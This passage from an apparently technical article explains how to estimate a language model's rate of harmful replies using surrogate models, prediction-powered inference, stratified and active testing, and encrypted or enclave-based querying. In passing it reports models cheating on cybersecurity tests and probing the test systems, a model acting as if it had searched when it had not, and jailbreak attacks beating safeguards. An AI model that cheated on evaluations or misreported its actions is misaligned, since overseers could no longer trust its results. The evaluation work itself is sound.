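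The plain requests ranked the models well but did not measure their risk under attack. Most models gave harmful replies to fewer than 5% of plain requests, but the full attack succeeded far more often. These invented figures show how both can be true.

| Model | Harmful replies to plain requests | Requests on which the full attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 20% |
| B | 1% | 45% |
| C | 2% | 70% |
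| D | 4% | 90% |

The two tests put the models in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But the rates from plain requests are 22 to 45 times too low. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the models.

Low rates also make small tests unreliable, because several models may give no harmful replies. Beyer and colleagues found that plain requests gave the best rankings only with about 50 or more prompts.

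An evaluator with results from both tests for many models could fit a curve that estimates a model's rate under attack from its rate on plain requests. This would take less effort than attacking the target, but the evaluator would still have to query it with plain requests. The results don't show that one model's labels describe another. The experiment also covered only models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters, so the relationship may differ for the largest ones.

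SSP-Bench provides better evidence for using surrogates to choose test prompts. It used a panel of three small open-weight models to help find informative prompts, then rebuilt the safety test with a panel of three stronger commercial models. The first panel refused 58.6% of the candidate prompts on average and the second 76.8%, but the two finished tests ranked other models almost identically (τ = 0.93). A surrogate's refusal rate can therefore be a poor estimate of the target model's even when the surrogate is good at finding useful prompts.

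### Filters, instructions and tools

A surrogate usually stands in for a model, but the hospital would buy a product built on that model. The provider may screen prompts, add hidden instructions and let the model use tools such as web search. Each of these can change the product's risk, even if the surrogate copies the underlying model perfectly.

Suppose the model alone would give harmful replies to a share r of prompts, and the provider's filter stops a share b of those replies. If the filter does nothing else, the product's risk is

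R_T = r × (1 − b).

With r = 10% and b = 60%, the risk is 4%, but a perfect copy of the model without the filter would give an estimate of 10%, two and a half times the true risk. The value of b depends on the kind of harm. A filter that looks for malicious requests may miss medical mistakes, so b could be close to zero for the hospital's messages.

The hospital could put a publicly available filter in front of the surrogate, but this may not reproduce the product's behaviour. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many of a protected system's refusals came from its filter and how many from the model behind it. They could tell the two apart because the filter always returned the same message. The filter produced 41–45% of the refusals when it received disguised requests as an attacker would send them. Its share was 0% when the harmful text was in a part of the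 input that it couldn't read, and 99% when the evaluators gave it the plain request behind the disguise, which a filter in a real product would not receive.

Overall refusal rates would not distinguish between these cases, so an evaluator who combined a surrogate with a filter might match the product's total refusals on one set of prompts but be far off on another. The filter's share of refusals also doesn't show how much harm it prevents, because the model might have refused some of the blocked requests anyway.

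Safeguards differ widely between products. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI describes a test of four leading models under identical conditions. Testers broke the safeguards of two models at little cost, but those of the other two held. Judging whether one product's safeguards work from tests of another could therefore give the wrong answer.

Hidden instructions can have large effects too. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions. With the basic instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, for instance by finding a published solution online. Stricter instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure reduced the models' average tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated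 more.

This makes it hard to correct for a system prompt that the evaluator can't see. If the target's prompt contains a strict safety rule and the surrogate's doesn't, the surrogate will usually look more dangerous than the target. If the hospital writes the system prompt itself, it can give both models the same one, but it would still have to test the target to learn whether the prompt affects both models in the same way.

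Tools affect which failures are possible. A model without web access could not have cheated by searching for a solution, however strong its tendency to cheat. The models in Kouremetis's experiment shifted from searching the web towards probing the systems that ran the test when they were given stricter instructions. When a model drafts patient messages, access to an up-to-date drug database might prevent some mistakes, while access to medical records could create new privacy risks. A surrogate's failures can be a useful guide to the product's only if both have the same tools and kinds of records.

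### Updates and substituted models

A surrogate label can also become outdated. Providers can update a model, adjust a filter or send some requests to a different model without changing the product's name. Fable 5's apps, for example, passed flagged prompts to Opus 4.8. Zhang and colleagues found that results from commercial models changed by up to 10 percentage points between collection dates. The providers may not have replaced the models, but a 10-point change would matter a great deal for a product with a risk of 5%.

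An evaluator who can send harmless prompts can look for changes in the model by sending the same set at regular intervals. Replies to the same prompt vary, so the evaluator needs to collect many on each date and compare overall patterns, such as length, vocabulary or refusal rate, between dates.

Large changes are fairly easy to detect. Suppose a model refuses 10% of 200 borderline questions in January and 20% in February. The difference is about 2.8 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A rise from 5% to 8% is much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a conventional 5% significance test, the evaluator would need about 1,050 replies in each month.

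If another company hosts an open-weight target, the evaluator can run the published weights privately and compare the replies with those from the hosted model. A mismatch can reveal a substituted or heavily compressed model, although different sampling settings or hidden instructions can also cause one. For a closed target, the evaluator has no independent copy and can only compare the product with its own earlier behaviour, which would not reveal a substitution made before the first test.

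Even a reliable sign of change doesn't show whether the product has become more dangerous. An update might alter a model's writing style without affecting its medical advice, or make its advice worse without visibly changing its answers to the harmless prompts. To tell whether the advice has become worse, the hospital would need to examine new drafts on medical questions.

If the hospital doesn't query the model, it depends on the provider to announce changes. It could ask for a contract that keeps the model version fixed and requires notice before any change to the model, its filters or its hidden instructions. The hospital would then know when its surrogate labels may be out of date.

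## How many target outputs are needed to correct the labels?

To estimate a risk of about 1% to within half a percentage point, an evaluator needs roughly 1,500 randomly chosen target outputs. Surrogate labels can reduce that number. In the example below, using them to adjust the estimate cuts the number by only about a sixth, but using them to choose which prompts to send to the target cuts it by almost two-thirds.

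In the earlier example, the target fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, and the surrogate labels flag 377 prompts, including 80 of those failures. Suppose the hospital can now obtain the target's outputs for 500 of the 10,000 prompts. A physician could grade them in about 17 hours, at two minutes each. The surrogate has already labelled the whole pool, so the hospital knows that R_S is exactly 3.77%.

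### Adjusting the estimate

The target's risk is the surrogate's risk plus the difference between the two. Since the hospital knows R_S, it only has to estimate the difference. It draws n prompts at random, obtains both labels for each, and calculates

estimate = R_S + (1/n) × the sum of (L_T(x) − L_S(x)) over the n sampled prompts.

The average difference across all the random samples the hospital might draw equals the difference in the whole pool. The estimate is therefore unbiased, or right on average, however poor the surrogate is. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and extended it from averages to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients. For averages, survey statisticians call it the difference estimator.

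The correction also works if a language model judged the surrogate's drafts and physicians judge the target's. The average difference then includes both the language model's judging mistakes and the differences between the surrogate and the target, and the formula removes both.

But an unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. Its standard error is √(variance / n), where the variance measures how much the averaged quantity differs from prompt to prompt. A target label has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The difference L_T(x) − L_S(x) is 1 on 0.2% of prompts, −1 on 2.97%, and 0 on the rest, so its variance is about 0.031. This is about three times as large because the labels disagree on 317 prompts, while the target fails on only 100. The hospital would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the surrogate and counting the failures among its 500 outputs.

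### Giving the surrogate less weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight λ:

estimate = sample average of L_T + λ × (R_S − sample average of L_S).

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 it ignores the surrogate. The variance per sampled output is

Var(L_T) − 2λ × Cov(L_T, L_S) + λ² × Var(L_S),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if the two labels tend to be positive on the same prompts. The variance is smallest at λ = Cov(L_T, L_S) / Var(L_S). Both models fail on 0.8% of prompts, so the covariance is 0.008 − 0.01 × 0.0377, or about 0.0076. Dividing by the surrogate label's variance of 0.0363 gives λ = 0.21. The variance of the estimate is then about 0.0083 per output, 16% lower than with no surrogate.

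The value 0.21 is the difference between the target's failure rates on flagged prompts (21.2%) and on the others (0.2%), so each extra flagged prompt in the sample adds about 0.21 failures on average. Suppose that the 500 prompts happen to include 24 flagged ones instead of the expected 19, and that the target fails on six. The raw failure rate is 1.2%, but 4.8% of the sample is flagged, compared with 3.77% of the pool. Subtracting 0.21 × 1.03 percentage points to correct for this excess gives 0.98%. With λ = 1, the hospital would subtract the full 1.03 points and get 0.17%, because it would be treating every extra flagged prompt as an extra failure.

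The hospital has to estimate λ from its sample, which will contain only about five failures. The proof that the best weight never does worse than ignoring the surrogate applies to large samples. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) proposes a version for small samples that pulls the estimated weight towards a more stable value. Arawjo's software reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

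Arawjo also gives a rule of thumb based on simulations. The correction is worthwhile if the squared correlation between surrogate and human labels is at least 0.4, and the surrogate labels are too poor to use if it is below 0.2. In the 10,000-prompt example it is 0.16, so the hospital would lose little by leaving out the correction.

The surrogate must also be independent of the sampled outputs. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a predictor and to correct it makes the predictor's errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. The same problem could arise if the hospital tried ten surrogates on its 500 outputs and kept the one that matched best. The hospital should use one batch of outputs to choose the surrogate and another to correct the labels.

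### Why the saving is rarely more than half

Better surrogate labels would help more, but only up to a point. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that cheap labels can't reduce the number of true labels an evaluator needs by more than half if:

- both kinds of label have only two possible values;
- the evaluator draws the outputs for true labelling independently and at random, with the same chance for every prompt;
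- the method is unbiased and uses only the labels, not the content of the prompts;
- the cheap labels match the true ones at least half the time, but no more often than the target succeeds.

Under the first three conditions, the weighted adjustment above is the best possible method. It divides the required number of outputs by at most 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two labels. The last condition keeps ρ² at or below 0.5, so the method can at most halve the number of outputs required.

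Suppose a surrogate close to this limit flagged all 100 of the target's failures and 100 harmless prompts. Its labels would match the target's on 99% of prompts, exactly as often as the target succeeds. But only half of its flags would be correct, ρ² would be 0.495, and the hospital would still need about half as many outputs as before. The surrogate in the earlier example matches on 96.8% of prompts, so the limit applies to it too, but it reduces the number of outputs needed by only 16%.

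When failures are rare, the last condition is hard to avoid, because a surrogate would have to disagree with the target on fewer than 1% of prompts. The earlier comparisons between models found much more disagreement. If the surrogate disagreed on only 50 of the 10,000 prompts, half as many as the target's failures, the limit would rise from two to four.

A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that surrogate labels will reduce the number of target outputs needed. If the target fails on 1% of prompts, a surrogate that flags a random 1% would be expected to match it on about 98% of prompts and to have the same overall risk, but its flags would contain no information about which prompts fail.

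Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies. The divisor stayed below 2, often well below, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no raised the savings somewhat. The hospital's surrogate will probably do worse because it labels each prompt without the target's answer, whereas these judges' labels depended on it.

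### Sending more of the risky prompts

The limit no longer applies if some prompts have a higher chance of selection than others. In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the pool into groups, samples at random within each, and weights each group's failure rate by the group's share of the pool. With flagged and unflagged prompts as the groups,

estimate = 0.0377 × failure rate among sampled flagged prompts + 0.9623 × failure rate among sampled unflagged prompts.

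This estimate is unbiased however the hospital divides the 500 queries, as long as each group gets at least one. If the hospital divides them in proportion to group size, about 19 go to flagged prompts and 481 to the rest. The variance is then 0.0083, the same as with the best weight.

The larger gain comes from sending more queries where the outcome is less certain. Neyman allocation gives each group queries in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. The standard deviation is 0.409 among flagged prompts, where about one in five fails, and 0.046 among the others, where almost none do. Multiplying these by the group sizes gives 0.0154 and 0.0438, so 26% of the queries, or 130, should go to flagged prompts. The variance is the square of the sum of these two products, about 0.0035, which is 65% lower than with no surrogate.

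The last column of the table shows how many outputs would give a 95% margin of error of half a percentage point, using the usual formula n = 1.96² × variance / 0.005². The formula does not account for the small gain in precision from never sending the same prompt twice.

| Method | Variance per output | Standard error with 500 outputs | Outputs for a margin of ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 0.0099 | 0.44 points | 1,520 |
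| Adjustment with λ = 1 | 0.0309 | 0.79 points | 4,750 |
| Adjustment with λ = 0.21 | 0.0083 | 0.41 points | 1,280 |
| 26% of queries to flagged prompts | 0.0035 | 0.26 points | 540 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives similar formulas for evaluators who want to test a hypothesis instead of reporting a margin. It warns that treating predictions as true labels when planning a study leads to underestimating the required sample size.

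The hospital can't calculate the 26% in advance, because it doesn't know the failure rate in either group. But a rough guess is good enough. Sending half the queries to flagged prompts would still make the variance 56% lower than with no surrogate. If the flags were worthless, the 26% split would raise the variance by about a quarter, but the estimate would remain unbiased.

Sending all 377 flagged prompts to the target would find the most failures, but it would make the risk estimate less precise. Only 123 queries would be left for the other 9,623 prompts, and the standard error would rise from about 0.26 to 0.39 percentage points.

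### A warning about the confidence interval

The estimate of 540 outputs is optimistic because the usual margin formula assumes that estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. With 500 queries, 370 go to unflagged prompts, where the hospital should expect only 0.77 failures and has a 46% chance of seeing none.

Suppose the target fails on 28 of the 130 flagged prompts sampled and none of the 370 unflagged ones. The estimated risk is 0.81%, and the normal formula gives a 95% interval of 0.55% to 1.08%. This interval is too narrow because the formula assumes that none of the 9,623 unflagged prompts would fail, based on a sample of 370. Finding no failures in that sample is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.8% among all unflagged prompts, which would roughly double the estimated risk. A single failure among the 370 would have raised the estimate to 1.07%.

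The hospital should instead calculate an exact binomial interval for each group and combine the two intervals. Exact intervals remain valid when there are few or no failures. After running simulations that support this caution, Arawjo warned against another common method, the bootstrap, for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. The bootstrap repeatedly resamples the observed data, so if the data contain no failures, neither do the resamples.

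### Using more than two groups

A yes-or-no flag discards information. If the surrogate wrote 20 drafts per prompt, the hospital could group the prompts by the share of harmful drafts, s(x), and also use that share to adjust the estimate within each group. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines grouping and adjustment. In its simulations, the combination did much better than adjustment alone when the predictions were more biased or noisier in some groups than in others, and about the same when the groups were alike. If the hospital grouped prompts only by the yes-or-no flag, adjusting within groups would add nothing, because every prompt in a group would have the same surrogate label.

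*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on recent models. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions whose ten answers all agree form one group, and the rest are split into four groups by how much their answers vary in meaning. The method then uses the surrogate's consistency within each group to guess how much the target's results will vary there.

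The targets came from the Qwen and GPT-5.4 families, and each had a smaller or weaker model as its surrogate. The tests used three sets of academic questions and one set of questions about images. With 70 graded answers, the method's mean squared error was up to 28% lower than with random sampling. The method needed 22.9% fewer graded answers on average to match the precision of random sampling.

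These savings are much smaller than the 65% in the invented example, partly because the method limits how unevenly it samples. It adds a constant of 0.75 to each group's estimated standard deviation, which can't exceed 0.5, so no question is more than about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as any other. In the example, a flagged prompt is about nine times as likely to be selected as an unflagged one. The limit protects the evaluator when the surrogate mispredicts where the target's results vary. There is also more to save when failures are rare, because random sampling then uses most of its queries on prompts where nothing goes wrong.

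### Active testing and its weights

*Active testing* gives every prompt its own chance of selection and can change those chances as results arrive. At each step, the evaluator:

1. uses a surrogate to predict the target's loss on every remaining prompt;
2. draws one prompt, with a probability proportional to its predicted loss;
3. obtains the true label for the target's output on that prompt;
4. updates the surrogate if this is affordable, and repeats until the budget runs out.

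Here the loss could simply be L_T, and the predicted loss would then be the surrogate's estimate of the chance of harm.

Because this procedure seeks out failures, a plain average of the results would make the target look worse than it is. *Active Testing* (2021) confirmed this in experiments with image classifiers. It corrected the bias with the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE), which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth had devised for a related problem. LURE multiplies the m-th observed loss by a weight v_m before averaging:

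estimate = (1/n) × the sum of v_m × loss_m over the n queries,

v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q_m) − 1).

N is the size of the pool, and q_m is the probability with which the evaluator chose the m-th prompt from those remaining. Before the m-th query, N − m + 1 prompts remain, so choosing uniformly at random gives q_m = 1 / (N − m + 1). Every weight is then 1, and LURE becomes the ordinary average. The factor (N − n)/(N − m) adjusts for never drawing the same prompt twice.

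On the first of the hospital's 500 queries, a prompt that was ten times as likely to be chosen as under random choice gets a weight of about 0.14, and one that was a tenth as likely gets about 9.6. These weights compensate for the unequal chances, so the estimate is unbiased. But a single failure with a weight of 9.6 adds 9.6/500, or 1.9 percentage points, to the estimate when the true risk is only 1%. The estimate can therefore be far off when the surrogate assigns a very low probability of failure to a prompt and the target fails on it.

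### Tests of active testing on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* applied the method to language models with less computation. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after each new label, whereas this one put up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt at the start and never updated it. The targets and surrogates were Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. Their tasks were to classify film reviews, financial news and hate speech, label sentences as subjective or objective, and answer MMLU questions.

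On the four classification tasks, active testing with Llama 2 surrogates reduced the squared error of the risk estimate by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Reductions of 25% to 50% were typical, and the largest was about 80%. A 32% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 18% smaller. The 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well even for the target ten times its size.

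The standard procedure uses the target's predictions for the entire pool to decide which items to label. This reduces grading but not queries, so it would not help the hospital. The researchers therefore also tried choosing items by the surrogate's uncertainty, without the target's predictions. This still worked well for the one combination they tested, the large Llama 2 model with the small one as its surrogate.

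In a further experiment, they already had the correct answers and wanted to run the target on as few items as possible. They favoured items on which the surrogate gave the correct answer a low probability. This beat random selection on three of the four classification tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth, financial news. The hospital's situation is similar because the target's outputs are scarce, but the hospital would use the judge's labels for the surrogate's drafts instead of correct answers.

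The method failed badly in one case. On film reviews, the large Llama 2 model was the surrogate for a target that was the same model with labelled examples in its prompt. After 400 labels, the squared error was about 3.4 times as large as with random sampling. The cause was wrong labels in the data set. Of the 45 reviews on which the target's loss was highest, 75% had the wrong label. When the researchers removed the reviews with high losses, the problem disappeared.

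The LURE weights probably explain why wrong labels did so much damage. Active testing rarely selects a review that both models confidently and correctly classify as positive. If it does select one and the review is wrongly labeled "negative", both the loss and the weight are large. In the hospital's case, a physician who wrongly marks a harmless draft as harmful could distort the estimate most when the surrogate rates the prompt as safe. A second physician should check any failure with a large weight.

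Weak surrogates were less harmful. The small Llama 2 model answered only 42% of MMLU questions correctly. When it guided the testing of the large model with examples, the squared error after 400 labels was about 30% larger than with random sampling. An evaluator can't detect such a loss from the estimate alone, so the researchers developed a bootstrap method for estimating the error from a single run. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time, and it was less reliable with fewer than 100 labels.

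Most of these models are now several years old, and all the tasks had one-word or one-letter answers. When Liu and colleagues tried LURE on longer answers from newer models, two versions that measured the surrogate's uncertainty in different ways both failed to beat random sampling. They blame the weights, which magnify every mismatch between surrogate and target. Their tests used questions with checkable final answers, so the results don't establish how either method would perform on patient messages. But mismatches are likely with free-text drafts and an unrelated surrogate, so a few groups with moderate weights are the safer choice.

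### Filling in the missing labels

A rival to LURE uses the surrogate for the estimate itself. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, train the surrogate on the labels collected so far, predict the loss for every item in the pool, and average the predictions:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of the surrogate's predicted loss over all N items.

An active surrogate estimator (ASE) has no weights that can become very large. It also makes better use of later queries than LURE does, because it recalculates every prediction when the surrogate improves. With LURE, the weight of an early query depends on how good the surrogate was at that time, and the evaluator can't revise it later. ASE chooses items on which the surrogate is uncertain and the answer would affect the risk estimate. On image classification, ASE gave more accurate estimates than LURE from the same number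 of labels.

In the language-model experiments, LURE was much more accurate than ASE, except for one target on hate speech, where ASE gave good results. The surrogates in these experiments stayed fixed, whereas Kossen and colleagues had kept retraining theirs. Because a fixed surrogate always makes the same predictions, ASE's estimate didn't change as the researchers collected more labels. LURE uses the surrogate only to choose which items to label, so a bad surrogate makes LURE's estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

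With a fixed surrogate, ASE has the same weakness as label transfer, because the estimate doesn't correct the surrogate's errors. ASE also needs the target's output on every item to make its predictions, and the hospital doesn't have those outputs. The hospital could train a model to predict target labels from the messages alone, but a random sample of 500 would give that model only about five failures to learn from.

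*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines active selection with the adjustment described earlier. It applies the LURE weights to L_T(x) − λ × (L_S(x) − R_S) instead of L_T(x). In tests on numerical tables and images, this was more accurate than LURE or ASE. The tests did not include language models.

One suggestion is to fix λ at 1 or, more cautiously, at ½ to avoid estimating it. The hospital shouldn't do this for rare failures. In the 10,000-prompt example with random sampling, λ = ½ gives a variance of 0.0113, about 15% higher than ignoring the surrogate would give. The suggestion relies on surrogate and target labels varying by similar amounts, but this surrogate flags almost four times as many prompts as the target fails on.

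### When the sample contains no failures

For the rarest harms, the hospital may query the target 500 times and see no failures at all. If the target fails on a share p of prompts, the chance of n independent random outputs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit of about 3/n, mentioned earlier, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

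With 500 outputs, the limit is 0.6%. A target that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of showing no failures across those 500 outputs. The hospital would need about 3,000 outputs to lower the limit to 0.1%, and 30,000, three times its pool, to lower it to 0.01%.

The limit also holds only if the judge detects every failure. If the judge detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to 3/(0.8 × n), or 0.75% for 500 outputs.

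A surrogate does little to improve this limit. If the sample contains no target failures, the estimated covariance between the labels is zero, so the best weight is zero and the adjustment disappears. Sending more flagged prompts can make the limit worse. If the hospital sent all 377 flagged prompts and 123 others and saw no failures, it could rule out failures on the flagged prompts, at least for those outputs. But up to 2.4% of the unflagged prompts, or about 2.3% of the pool, might still fail. A random sample of 500, also without failures, would have given a limit of 0.6%.

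The hospital could avoid this only by assuming that the target fails no more often on unflagged prompts than on flagged ones. That assumption would be reasonable if the surrogate and the target had similar weaknesses, but a test that finds no failures gives no evidence that they do.

Asking for several replies to each message doesn't help much either. Replies to the same message tend to succeed or fail together, so five replies to each of 100 messages give less information than 500 independent outputs. Five harmless replies also don't show that a message is safe. The 3/n approximation is too rough for so few replies, but the exact 95% upper limit on the message's rate of harmful replies is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%.

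*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studied prompts from the safety benchmark AIRBench that had produced no failures in five replies. Some had hidden failures, which appeared only when the researchers generated more replies. The researchers ranked the prompts by their wording and their similarity to other prompts. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the observed hidden failures for a Qwen model and 18.7% for a Gemma model, whereas a random 10% would be expected to contain 10%. The ranking is useful for choosing which prompts to query further, but about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures were outside the top 10%.

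## Can the real model be queried without exposing the data?

The corrections in the previous section need several hundred target outputs, which the hospital would normally get by sending its patients' messages to the provider. It can avoid this by sending other messages, encoding the real ones, or having the target run on a computer that neither side can inspect. It can also let the developer run the test, but then the developer usually sees the messages.

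### Sending public messages instead

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI uses to forecast how a new model will behave after release. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

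For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and scoring rules in advance. It revised the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had seen how the model behaved. The main hypothesis was that the simulation's forecasts would be more accurate than assuming each kind of misbehaviour stayed as common as with the previous model. The results did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds but not overall, partly because many rates had barely changed.

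The simulation did better against forecasts based on difficult prompts that had caused failures before (p = 0.047). But Williams and colleagues do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected mistakes in the data after seeing the outcomes. In their most favourable comparison, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with seven for the difficult prompts. That comparison pools three releases, two of which they analysed only in retrospect.

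The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations. The misbehaviour rates still differed from those in real use, so the test set-up caused the error. Without the set-up problem, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

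Tools are difficult to reproduce because their responses depend on files and websites that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore had a language model imitate the tools, and tried this on coding sessions by its own staff. Another model then had to pick the real session over the simulated one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services. A hospital whose target looks up patient records would need a similar imitation of its records system.

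Outsiders without access to OpenAI's conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models continue 100,000 of these chats. The estimated rates differed from the real ones by an average factor of 2.44, so an evaluator might estimate a true risk of 5% as 2% or 12%. With recent private conversations, the average factor was 1.75. The public chats also worked much less well for agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work.

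Another advantage of real messages over invented ones is that models are less likely to recognise them as a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from ordinary use, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional test items as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones.

If the hospital sends publicly available health questions to the target, the labels describe the target's own behaviour, so the hospital doesn't have to ask whether a surrogate resembles it. However, the labels are for those questions rather than for patients' messages, so the hospital has to ask how similar the two sets are. This is easier to investigate than a surrogate's resemblance to the target, because the hospital has both sets.

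For example, the hospital can adjust for differences in subject matter. Suppose 30% of its patients' messages are about medicines, but only 5% of the public questions are. If the target gives harmful advice on 4% of the public medicine questions and 0.5% of the others, its risk on the public set is about 0.7%. With the patients' mix of subjects, the estimate is

0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 0.5% = 1.55%.

This assumes that patients' medicine questions are no harder than the public ones. Running a surrogate privately on both sets can help the hospital test that assumption. If the surrogate fails twice as often on the patients' medicine questions, the 4% is probably too low.

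### Encoding the messages

To get replies to the real messages, the hospital could make the messages unreadable before sending them. *AlienLM* (Kim and Kang, 2026) swaps each token in the model's vocabulary for another according to a secret list; with one such list, "come here" becomes "world cup". The client's computer encodes the prompt and decodes the reply, so the provider handles only encoded text.

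A model cannot interpret the encoded text without training, so Kim and Kang fine-tune the target on up to 450,000 encoded examples, using only the kind of fine-tuning service some providers offer. They put the cost at a few hundred dollars. They pair tokens that look different but have related meanings to make the code easier to learn.

They tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. After training, the models kept between 82% and 87% of their usual average score on seven tests. Llama 3 8B's average fell from 64.8% to 52.9%. Encoding only a fifth of the vocabulary preserved 93% of Llama's usual score but left most words readable.

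Kim and Kang mostly failed to break the code. Given 20 messages in both coded and readable form, GPT-5.1 could not translate others into readable text. An attacker who pooled 1,000 such pairs from several users recovered about 6% of the tokens. These results cover only particular attacks, and Kim and Kang claim no formal guarantee.

The training data may be a weak point. The code replaces tokens one by one and in order, so anyone who has both the original and encoded versions of a message can work out the replacement for every token in it. Kim and Kang trained on public examples. If a customer did the same, a provider that guessed the data set could match the encoded examples to the originals by length and reconstruct much of the list of replacements. The hospital should therefore train on examples that nobody else has.

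Even if the code is secure, the hospital would be testing a fine-tuned model instead of the deployed one. Kim and Kang found that average safety scores fell for every model, with the largest drops on tests with jailbreaks. Most ability scores fell too, but both Qwen models improved on a math test, one of them from 72.9% to 80.7%, perhaps because the training included many reasoning problems. The provider's filters may also behave differently on text they cannot decode.

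The adapted target is therefore best treated as a closely related surrogate. The hospital can check it by sending invented messages to both models, each in plain form to the deployed target and in encoded form to the adapted one, and comparing the labels.

A simpler way to disguise the data is to remove names and other identifying details. Kim and Kang mention PAPILLON, a system that uses a local model for this. The deployed target can then answer without retraining, but the provider can read everything that wasn't removed. That may be enough privacy for some patient messages, but it does not help a benchmark maker who needs to keep the questions themselves secret.

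### Running the test in a sealed environment

The messages and the model's weights can both stay secret if the model processes the messages on a computer that neither side can inspect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, a 2025 position paper, argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. *TRUCE* (2024) had already proposed solutions, including a trusted third party that receives both the model and the test data.

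Such a third party would operate what is often called a clean room. The target would run at normal speed there, but the operator's staff might be able to see everything. Developers are also reluctant to let their weights leave the company. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a leading model's unencrypted weights to keep a benchmark secret.

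A *hardware enclave* reduces the need to trust the operator. It is a protected part of a computer whose chip encrypts the memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. A test works roughly as follows:

1. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded in the enclave and signs it. This signed record is called an attestation.
2. The hospital and the developer each check that the fingerprint matches software they have approved.
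3. The hospital sends its messages and the developer sends the weights, both encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
4. The enclave runs the model and releases only the results that both sides have agreed on.

In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), a prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters in an Amazon enclave. The prototype was slow because the enclave had no graphics processor (GPU). The table compares the prototype with similar hardware without an enclave and with a GPU running the uncompressed model.

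| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

The test was about 48 times as expensive in the enclave. The enclave itself roughly doubled the price, and the lack of a GPU accounts for most of the rest. If the hospital wanted 20,000 replies of 500 tokens each, one such enclave would need about 63 days and cost $580. For a random sample of 500 replies, it would need about 38 hours and cost less than $15. The overhead would be tolerable for a small sample, but a leading commercial model would not fit in this enclave. Schnabl and colleagues think an enclave with a suitable GPU could reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

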